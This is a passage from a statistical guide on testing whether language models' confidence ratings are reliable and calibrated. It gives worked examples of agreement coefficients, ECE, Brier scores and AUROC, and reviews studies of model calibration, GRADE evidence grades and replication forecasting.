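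The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from raters or noise. It treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers, so it suits averages over several runs better than single ratings from 1 to 5. It has several forms, and testers should say which one they used. Suppose one model rates four claims 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The "consistency" form gives a perfect 1, because the second model's ratings are always exactly one point lower. The "absolute agreement" form gives 0.77. Absolute agreement is the better choice when each rating stands for a probability, because a 3 and a 4 then stand for different probabilities.

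Gwet's coefficient, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement by multiplying each point's share of all ratings by 1 minus that share, adding up the results, and dividing the total by one less than the number of points on the scale. This estimate falls as the ratings bunch together, whereas kappa's rises. Researchers tend to use Gwet's coefficient when one category dominates, because kappa can then be low despite high percent agreement. A variant, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses.

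A tester should report each rater's average alongside these measures, because anyone relying on the level of the grades needs to know if one rater is stricter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades for legal answers with those of a human team, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 323 answers, quadratic kappa was 0.635, ordinal alpha was 0.667, and 83% of the grades were within one point of each other. But the model was about half a point stricter on average, and it judged 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the humans.

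### When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5

Language models tend to use only a few values on a scale, as Dai and Wang found, and this makes agreement hard to interpret. Suppose two raters rate 100 claims and use only the top two points:

| | Second rater gives 4 | Second rater gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater gives 4** | 85 | 6 |
| **First rater gives 5** | 6 | 3 |

Two raters agree on 88 of 100 claims, and each gives 91 claims a 4 and 9 claims a 5. If they had assigned those ratings at random, we would expect both to give a 4 to 82.8% of the claims (0.91 × 0.91) and a 5 to 0.8% (0.09 × 0.09), for a chance agreement of 83.6%. Their actual agreement is 4.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 16.4, so kappa is 4.4 / 16.4, or about 0.27. If each had given 50 claims a 4 and 50 a 5, the same 88% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.76.

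Weighting makes no difference here, because every disagreement is exactly one point. The choice of coefficient makes an enormous difference, though:

| Measure | These two raters | Same numbers of 4s and 5s, placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 88% | 84% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa, plain or weighted | 0.27 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordered | 0.27 | about 0 |
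| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.27 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Switching to Gwet's coefficient, as some people do when they call the low kappa a paradox, isn't a good solution for confidence ratings. The right-hand column shows that raters who paid no attention to the claims would still get an AC1 of 0.83 and an AC2 of 0.99, because these coefficients mostly reflect a shared habit of writing 4. That might be fine for testing whether the raters use the scale in a similar way. But a confidence rating is meant to tell claims apart, and kappa shows that these two raters barely agree on which claims deserve a 5.

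The table of counts is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any coefficient they like from it. Percent agreement, kappa, and the agreement for each point on the scale should accompany it. When one of these raters gives a 4, the other agrees 93% of the time (85 of 91), but when one gives a 5, the other agrees 33% of the time (3 of 9).

Kappa also needs a margin of error. The usual formula for large samples gives a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.57, so 100 claims are too few here to distinguish moderate agreement from agreement by chance. Kappa would have been 0.44 if the raters had agreed on a 5 for two more claims, one that only the first rater had scored 5 and one that only the second had.

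All 100 claims may deserve a 4 or a 5. To check whether the model can use the lower points, the tester can add some claims that should get them, such as obvious falsehoods. This will probably raise kappa, since any rater can tell an obvious falsehood from a plausible claim. But the raters might be no better at telling a 4 from a 5, so the tester should keep the result for the original claims separate.

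### Why raters can agree and be wrong

If a model gave each of the 1,000 claims in the invented example the same rating on every run, its kappa across runs would be 1, even under key B, where its ratings are worthless.

Real ratings can also be repeatable but uninformative. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the grading criteria and the model answer, GPT-4o's grades repeated almost as well as before, with alpha falling from 0.908 to 0.896, but their correlation with human grades fell from 0.666 to 0.487. On one of the question sets used by Xia and colleagues, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but differed from accuracy by about 61 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.61).

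Repeating the question instead of the rating did not expose every error in Meyer and colleagues' small test, where the models gave some of their wrong answers every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined repeated questioning on a much larger scale, with 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. They asked each question 50 times, using graduate-level science questions with four options (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). Ding then tested whether the most common answer was more likely to be correct when a larger share of the answers matched it. The rank correlation between that share and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

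The largest model was the most consistent, but its consistency was the least useful guide to whether its answers were correct. On 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its answers matched, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran the model got a consistently wrong result, so these errors weren't confined to one session. Some of the consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the model's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. A few of the answer keys may also be faulty, which would make the models look worse than they are.

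Ding also compared repeated answers with stated confidence, using the medium-sized model and 50 GPQA questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 and 0.21 respectively, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few questions. Repetition was more useful for saving effort, since stopping as soon as the answers settled cut the number of runs by 60% without raising the error rate.

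A second model offers limited protection because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

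Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model errs and how tempting each question's wrong options are. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more errors than this baseline predicted. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least in common, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. Choosing a second model that writes differently from the first therefore seems sensible, although the link is modest and may not hold for a given pair.

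Shared errors also affect a model that rates another model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models for the opposite reason.

Adding more models doesn't prevent shared errors. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If that figure includes questions that only one model got wrong, it overstates the overlap, since a single model always agrees with itself.) A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If each model had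 been that accurate and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Some shared failures have simple causes, such as the models not having seen the document a question was about, or a court ruling having come after their training. Fifteen models that lack the same document can easily make the same plausible guess. Statistical methods that infer accuracy from agreement have to make some assumption about these shared errors.

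### What low agreement rules out

Even without an answer key, disagreement between two models can prove more about their accuracy than agreement can. If they give different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ on 30 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one of them answered no more than 85 correctly.

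*From Prompts to Constructs* states that the highest correlation ratings can show with a perfectly measured outcome is the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most about 0.63. Good human questionnaires usually have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90. If the two raters in the worked example were two runs of the same model, the reliability would be 0.27 and the maximum correlation about 0.52. Averaging five runs would raise the reliability to about 0.65 and the maximum correlation to about 0.8, if the errors in each run are random and independent.

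Each run of those ratings gave nine claims a 5, but only three claims got a 5 both times. A user who skipped checking the 5s from one run would therefore be relying heavily on luck, because they would have skipped a mostly different set of claims using the other run.

Ratings can be calibrated even when agreement is low, as the earlier example of ratings that swap between runs shows. When two different models have low agreement, one may still be an excellent rater and the other useless, but their disagreement can't show which.

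## Testing the ratings on questions with known answers

A tester can distinguish good confidence ratings from useless ones by using a known-answer set, a collection of questions with established answers. The model answers the questions and rates its answers as usual, and the tester counts how many answers at each rating are correct. This measures calibration directly, but on different questions from the ones the user cares about.

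### Building the set

The questions with known answers should resemble the target questions as closely as possible. If the targets are 1,000 claims about ancient history, published trivia questions are convenient but a poor match. Better choices are claims that historians once disputed and an excavation has since settled, and claims that a specialist can look up in a catalogue. The known-answer claims should have about the same length, form and mix of topics as the target claims, and some should be hard.

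The test also has to use the same task and rating format as the real ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user, so a test in which the model rates its own answers is a poor guide to how it will rate other people's claims. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, five small Qwen2.5 models gave their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, so good results for the numbers would have been weak evidence that the labels were reliable.

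The model may also have seen the answers to published questions in training. Newly written questions and questions about events after the model's training ended avoid this problem.

The tester should write the marking rule before seeing any ratings, and check some of the marks by hand. When people checked 200 automatic marks for the Qwen2.5 study, they found five errors. In each case, the program had rejected a correct maths answer because of its formatting. Errors like these make a model look more overconfident than it is.

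Dropping answers that are awkward to mark can change the question set a lot. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) kept only the questions for which all 11 models gave a usable answer. That left 995 of 1,000 science questions but only 86 of 230 logic questions, which were among the hardest. A tester should at least report refusals and unusable answers separately for each kind of question.

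### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with known answers, and its ratings fall in the same proportions as those of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example. The last column shows the provisional probability for each point on the scale.

| Rating | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11–60% | 10% |
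| 2 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26–66% | 30% |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 45–74% | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 56 | 70% | 59–79% | 70% |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% | 90% |
| All | 200 | 132 | 66% | 59–72% | 64% (average) |

The overall averages are only two points apart, which hides larger errors in both directions. The 1s, 2s and 3s are underconfident and the 5s are overconfident. ECE stops these errors from cancelling out by ignoring their direction:

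ECE = sum over ratings of (share of answers with that rating) × |accuracy − stated probability|

Here the ECE is (10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.10 + 80 × 0 + 50 × 0.10) / 200, or 0.07. On a 0–100 scale, the tester would first have to group the ratings into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.10 for nine predictions using five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18. A five-point scale avoids this problem because each rating is its own bin.

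Even on a five-point scale, chance errors raise ECE because they can't cancel out. With these numbers of answers, perfectly calibrated ratings would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so much of the 0.07 could be due to chance.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

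A correct 5 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong 5 adds 0.81. The total for all 200 answers is 43.2, so the Brier score is 0.216. A model that stated 66% for every answer would score 0.224, which is slightly worse. The score combines calibration and discrimination, and the tester can separate them:

0.216 = 0.224 + 0.009 − 0.017

The 0.224 is the score for always stating 66%. The 0.009 is the penalty for poor calibration, the average squared gap between accuracy and stated probability. The 0.017 is the reward for resolution, the average squared gap between the accuracy at each rating and the overall 66%. The ratings do separate the answers by accuracy, but poor calibration cancels about half of the benefit. The lead of 0.008 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so 200 answers aren't enough to show that the stated probabilities are better than always stating 66%.

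AUROC measures only discrimination:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the 132 correct answers with each of the 68 wrong ones gives 8,976 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 4,719 pairs, and 2,248 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (4,719 + 1,124) / 8,976, or about 0.65, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.73. This is better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but the wrong answer still has the higher rating in 2,009 pairs.

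### What the intervals rule out

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when there are few answers. For an accuracy of p on n answers, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With only ten answers, the true accuracy of the 1s could be as low as 11% or as high as 60%. The test therefore doesn't show that an answer rated 1 is probably wrong, or that the 1s are less accurate than the 3s. The 5s were right more often than the 4s by ten percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from −5 to 25 points, so the test doesn't show that 5s are more accurate than 4s either.

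The 5s look overconfident, because 90% is just above the top of their interval, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. With five separate intervals, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one misses the true accuracy. The intervals also account only for chance in which questions were selected, not for the possibility that all 200 are about the wrong subject.

### Whether accuracy rises with each point

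A simpler test, which needs no stated probabilities, is to check whether accuracy rises with the rating. In the example it does, with accuracies of 30%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 80%. None of the four increases is large enough to be convincing by itself. But a standard test for a trend (the Cochran–Armitage test) uses all 200 answers at once, and ratings unrelated to correctness would produce a trend this strong only about once in 10,000 tries. The tester can therefore be confident that accuracy generally rises with the rating, but can't be sure that it rises at every step.

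Merging some of the ratings gives a firmer result. Of the answers rated 1 to 3, 36 of 70 were correct (51%), compared with 96 of the 130 rated 4 or 5 (74%). The interval for this difference runs from 8 to 36 percentage points. Before marking the answers, the tester should decide which ratings to merge, since trying several groupings and reporting the best one would exaggerate the difference.

### How a useless rating gets a perfect ECE

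A model that gave "66%" for all 200 answers would have an ECE of zero, which is better than the example model's 0.07. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so its ratings wouldn't help anyone choose which fifty of the 1,000 claims to check. If the example's results held for those claims, the fifty rated 1 would contain about 35 errors, compared with 17 in a random fifty.

The same thing happens with real models, in a milder form. In tests of the small Qwen2.5 models, researchers turned the five confidence labels into probabilities and compared them with how often the models repeated an answer across ten tries. They used the 842 questions for which they had both measures, and overall accuracy was 28%. The labels had the better ECE (0.033 compared with 0.068) because their probabilities were close to the average accuracy. Repetition had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 compared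 with 0.171).

A near-constant rating also stops looking calibrated when accuracy changes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes models that gave almost the same confidence for every image. In most conditions, their ECE was between about 0.02 and 0.12. When the images were very dark, accuracy collapsed but stated confidence barely changed, so ECE rose to 0.65. Testers who report ECE should therefore also report AUROC and the number of answers at each rating.

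### Replacing ratings with observed accuracy

The simplest way to recalibrate a model's ratings is to replace each one with the accuracy of the answers given that rating in the known-answer set. In the example, users would read a 1 as 30% and a 5 as 80%. This removes the calibration penalty and lowers the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.207. AUROC stays at 0.65 because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

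The tester can't use the same 200 answers to show that recalibration worked, because recalibration makes the ECE on those answers zero even if the ratings are uninformative. The researchers in the Qwen2.5 study had this problem when they first scored each label by its own accuracy, so they switched to fixed probabilities. The proper check is to recalibrate on one group of questions and calculate ECE on another.

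Treating a rating of 1 as a 30% chance of being correct relies on just ten answers, so the merged figures of 51% for ratings of 1 to 3 and 74% for ratings of 4 and 5 would be safer. If answers with a lower rating are more accurate than answers with a higher one, the tester can merge those two ratings as well, unless there are enough answers to show that the reversal is real.

ECE can improve a lot without making wrong answers easier to find. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that some recalibration methods worked mainly by lowering all of a model's confidence scores until their average was close to its accuracy.

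### Results for current models

Developers rarely publish these tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked recent technical reports and model cards from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers.

In *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. The first author wrote the questions, and the team has kept them private. A quarter involve spatial reasoning, a quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for a specific word in a well-known text. The rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, meaning that they have a correct answer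 but a model has almost no way of knowing it.

The models chose one of four options and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they were right. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess. If a model refused to answer, the researchers assigned it a random option and a confidence of 25%. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column, which isn't from the study, gives the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

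| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
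| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Claude's confidence was more informative. Compared with giving every answer the same confidence, Claude's stated confidence lowered its Brier score by 44%, while Gemini's lowered its score by 28%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always saying 25%. That is a strange standard for a model that mostly knows the answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says so would score 0.21 and fail it. Compared with a constant, Claude Opus 4.1 did better, although it is one of the five. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

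These results show that some models can state useful probabilities, but the test probably makes this easier than most real tasks would. The calculations were easy for nearly all the models, and nobody could be expected to answer the unknowable questions. A model could therefore score much better just by recognising the type of question, which wouldn't help it rank 1,000 similar claims about ancient history. The study doesn't report AUROC for each type, which would have shown how much this helped. The human result is also unreliable, because it comes from one person and the accuracies given for the four question types average 66%, not 70.5%.

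Newer models don't always use the scale so well. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, equivalent to a 5 on a five-point scale, and 83% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 used the scale better. It gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90, and 95% of those were correct, compared with 69% of the other 26.

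When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among many others, the six models gave a confidence of at least 80 to 72% of their answers that were marked wrong. A provisional re-marking lowered that to about 50%, because the original marking program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

Smaller open models look worse. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 models with downloadable weights. In the ordinary chat models, stated confidence had no visible relationship with accuracy. Models trained to reason at length did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions.

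### From answerable questions to unanswerable ones

To apply the table of 200 answers to the 1,000 claims, a user has to assume that answers and claims with the same rating are equally likely to be correct. The two sets in the example have the same proportion of each rating, which is reassuring but proves little, since keys A and B earlier also shared the same ratings.

The accuracy of answers rated 4 can differ between the known-answer set and the target claims even if the model treats each question the same way in both. Suppose a model gives a 4 to some easy questions, of which it gets 80% right, and to some hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. If two-thirds of the 4s in the known-answer set are easy questions, 70% of the 4s will be correct. If only a third of the 4s among the target claims are easy, 60% will be correct.

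This is likely to happen because questions with known answers aren't a random sample of all questions. Someone has already settled them, so they tend to be better documented, and the model has probably read more about them. Researchers also prefer questions that a program can mark. Müller and colleagues were interested in long scientific answers, but they used multiple-choice and arithmetic questions because they needed verifiable answers to calculate their measures. Some test sets have the opposite bias because their creators deliberately picked questions that models get wrong.

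Suppose the 200 questions are the fifth of the 1,000 claims that someone could mark. The model rated 400 of the claims 4. Of these, 80 have been marked, and 56 of those were correct. If the 80 were a random sample, the accuracy of all the 4s would probably be between 59% and 79%. If they were just the ones that were easy to mark, the other 320 could all be wrong or all be right, so from the marks alone we can conclude only that the accuracy is between 14% and 94%. To narrow that range, we would need an argument that the marked and unmarked claims are alike.

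Studies of difficulty suggest that models are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Michael and colleagues gave their 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening the range made the question easier without changing the subject, and the researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Because the models were underconfident on the easy version, recalibrating on it would have raised their confidence and worsened their already severe overconfidence on the hard version.

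Better models may have less of this problem. The five reasoning models' stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. However, the difficulty was obvious from the question, since a 1-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. With an obscure historical claim, the model has to work out how little it knows without such a clue.

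Training a model to state its confidence doesn't necessarily solve this either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accurate confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of maths problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

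In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after working through maths problems. Their method also had the best ECE and Brier score of those they compared on graduate-level science questions and on one of two sets of factual questions. That is a reason to prefer their method for a new subject, but it doesn't show that a rating of 4 will be as accurate there as it was in the original subject. In Liu and Cohan's work on hedging phrases, described earlier, the error more than doubled when the questions came from a different set.

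No study can measure whether a rating's accuracy carries over to questions that nobody can mark. But a tester can check whether it carries over between two parts of the known-answer set, chosen so that the second differs from the first in the way the target questions differ from the whole set. The historian, for example, might recalibrate on well-documented periods and test on poorly documented ones. If the 4s are right 70% of the time in the first part and 50% in the second, the historian shouldn't apply the 70% figure to even more obscure claims. If both figures are close to 70%, the assumption that accuracy carries over has passed one fair test, and the next test should use even harder questions.

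## Using later evidence in place of the true answer

A historian can't look up whether drought caused the Bronze Age collapse. But suppose a team is about to drill a sediment core from a lake in the region. If drought did cause the collapse, the core should show a severe drought around 1200 BC. The historian can record that prediction and a model's rating of the causal claim now, then score the rating when the team publishes. The core's result is a stand-in outcome, an observation used in place of the true answer.

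The historian has to name the result in advance, for the same reason a tester has to set the percentage for each rating before marking any answers. Later evidence also tends to test a narrower claim than the original. A core could show that there was a drought, but not that it was the "primary" cause of anything, so the model should rate the narrower claim separately.

### How an imperfect stand-in distorts the results

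A core can miss a real drought or suggest one that never happened. Suppose a stand-in gives a "yes" for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Then:

share of yeses = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − accuracy)

| Rating | Accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model | Expected share of yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 59% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% |

A tester who compared the share of yeses directly with the stated probabilities would call this model overconfident by 17 points at the top rating and underconfident by 7 at the bottom one. Discrimination also looks worse. Under key A in the invented example, the AUROC is 0.76 against the truth but 0.65 against this stand-in. The tester would also need about 175 claims at each rating, rather than about 60 with the truth, to have an 80% chance of detecting that this model's 5s are more accurate than its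 4s.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo the distortion:

accuracy = (share of yeses − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1)

If 66% of the 5s get a yes, their estimated accuracy is 80%. But the error rates are usually guesses, and the formula assumes these rates are the same at every rating. If a model gave its 5s to famous claims, and journals seldom published evidence against them, the 5s would get extra yeses whether or not they were true. The formula would then overestimate their accuracy.

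### Testing GRADE, medicine's confidence scale

Researchers have tested a medical confidence scale in this way. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) sorts the evidence on a treatment's effect into four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers choose a level by checking for problems such as biased trials, imprecise estimates and inconsistent results. A US government programme uses a version that calls the bottom level "insufficient" and defines the grade as how confident reviewers are that an estimate is close to the true effect and likely to remain stable as new studies appear.

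Researchers can rarely establish the true effect, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, used the stability of estimates as a substitute. They took 50 bodies of evidence from 37 reports by Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical trials. Each body of evidence had more than eight randomised trials and a high grade. An investigator put the trials in order of publication and pooled only the earlier ones, for example the first four or the first six. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, like those a reviewer might have seen years earlier.

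Thirteen professional reviewers then graded the partial bodies of evidence, with two reviewers for each. The two graded independently, without knowing the final result, and settled any differences afterwards. The intraclass correlation between their independent grades, a measure of reliability, was 0.56 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.68).

Gartlehner and colleagues counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, using three definitions of "similar". For the expected shares, they used an earlier survey that asked people who produce and use medical reviews how often estimates with each grade should stay stable.

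| Grade | Bodies of evidence | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71–76%, depending on the definition |
| Moderate | 68 | A range that includes 71% | About as expected |
| Low | 51 | At most 60% | More than expected |
| Insufficient | 24 | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

The stable estimates had only slightly higher grades than the unstable ones. The concordance index, calculated the same way as AUROC, was 0.56 to 0.58 across the three definitions, and the lower bounds of its intervals were between 0.47 and 0.50.

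The evidence against the top grade is weaker than it looks, because the 71% is only 12 of 17 and its Wilson interval, 47% to 87%, just includes the expected 86%. The result for "insufficient" is firmer, because its interval lay entirely above the expected range on two of the three definitions. All these intervals should be wider, since the 160 partial bodies of evidence came from only 50 complete ones.

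Gartlehner and colleagues also ran nine statistical tests of calibration, and eight showed a mismatch. They then chose the value in each expected range that was closest to what they had observed. With those values, calibration was satisfactory under two of the three definitions. A tester who commits to one number per level can't adjust the standard in this way.

### Whether the GRADE test is circular

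The test used GRADE's own top grade to choose its "gold standards", and Gartlehner and colleagues accepted the Cochrane authors' high grades without checking them. An early grade can't make an early estimate match a later one, so GRADE could still fail the test despite this apparent circularity, and it largely did.

An early estimate can match the final one and still be wrong. If all the trials of a drug share a flaw, such as patients guessing which treatment they received, the two estimates will agree and both will be wrong. The final estimates also included the early trials, so when eight of ten trials are already in the pool, the last two can't change the estimate much. This overlap should have helped GRADE, because larger pools tend to get higher grades and are also more likely to match the final estimate.

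Selection probably favored the low-grade estimates. Every partial body of evidence came from a topic where the evidence eventually earned a high grade, which much low-grade evidence never does. The early evidence on these topics may have been unusually good, which would explain why so many low-grade estimates held up. Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low and insufficient grades were too strict, but their sample can't show this for low-grade evidence in general.

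### What happened when Cochrane updated its reviews

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids that selection by following 150 Cochrane reviews of all grades until their authors updated them with new data. It counts an estimate as stable if its direction and statistical significance stayed the same.

| Original grade | Reviews | Stable after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
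| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) |

The top grade did much better than in the earlier study. But the three lower grades showed no clear order, and the sizes of the changes didn't separate them consistently either. The counts give an AUROC of about 0.60. Merging the three lower grades reduces it only to 0.59, so the four-level scale was hardly better at predicting this outcome than a simple label of "high" or "not high".

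Using stability in place of the true answer may be partly to blame. A very imprecise estimate usually isn't statistically significant, and it probably still won't be after one more small trial. It then counts as stable, even though neither version of the review provided much evidence about the treatment. A fairer test would count an estimate as stable only after a minimum amount of new evidence had been added.

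Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, used a different outcome, the updated review's grade. Across 207 pairs of reviews, the odds that a low or very low grade rose into the top two levels were 2.1 times the odds that a moderate or high grade moved down. The direction is encouraging for GRADE, but this tests GRADE ratings against later GRADE ratings. New trials usually make an estimate more precise, and precision raises the grade, so low grades would tend to rise even if they had been a poor guide to the true effect. Djulbegovic and colleagues also compared treatment effects and found no systematic difference between reviews whose grades rose and those whose grades fell, although only 16 reviews in that comparison had a falling grade.

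### Experts and machines in the SCORE programme

Replication is a more independent stand-in, because new researchers test the same claim on data the original study didn't use. It was the basis of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to test whether people or machines could assign useful confidence scores to published claims. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme began in 2019, drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and reported its main results in 2026.

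*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. A replication succeeded if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. About 49% of the papers passed, or 55% of the claims if each is counted separately.

Two groups of people had made forecasts. In one project, repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. In the other, Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to the replication results, and the organisers read the market prices as probabilities. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, report a median AUROC of 0.76 for both. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly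 and the discussion groups 68%. (The Center's announcement gives higher figures, 76% for the discussion groups and 78% for the markets, because it quotes each method's best-performing metric.)

The projects covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. If about half of the 37 succeeded, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. So the forecasts were probably better than chance, but 37 outcomes are far too few to show how good the forecasts were or which method was better.

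Machine systems did worse than the experts at predicting which claims would replicate. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) built three systems to predict the experts' judgements. The systems' scores modestly matched the spread of expert opinion but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. So a machine can learn to score claims somewhat as experts do without learning what made the experts' scores informative.

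### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science ran a public competition to see whether newer methods could do better. Each team received the text of a claim, details of the article and some statistics, such as the effect size and p-value. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, to score the claim's chance of replication from 0 to 1. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE. According to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), the first-round outcomes were not yet public when teams submitted their scores.

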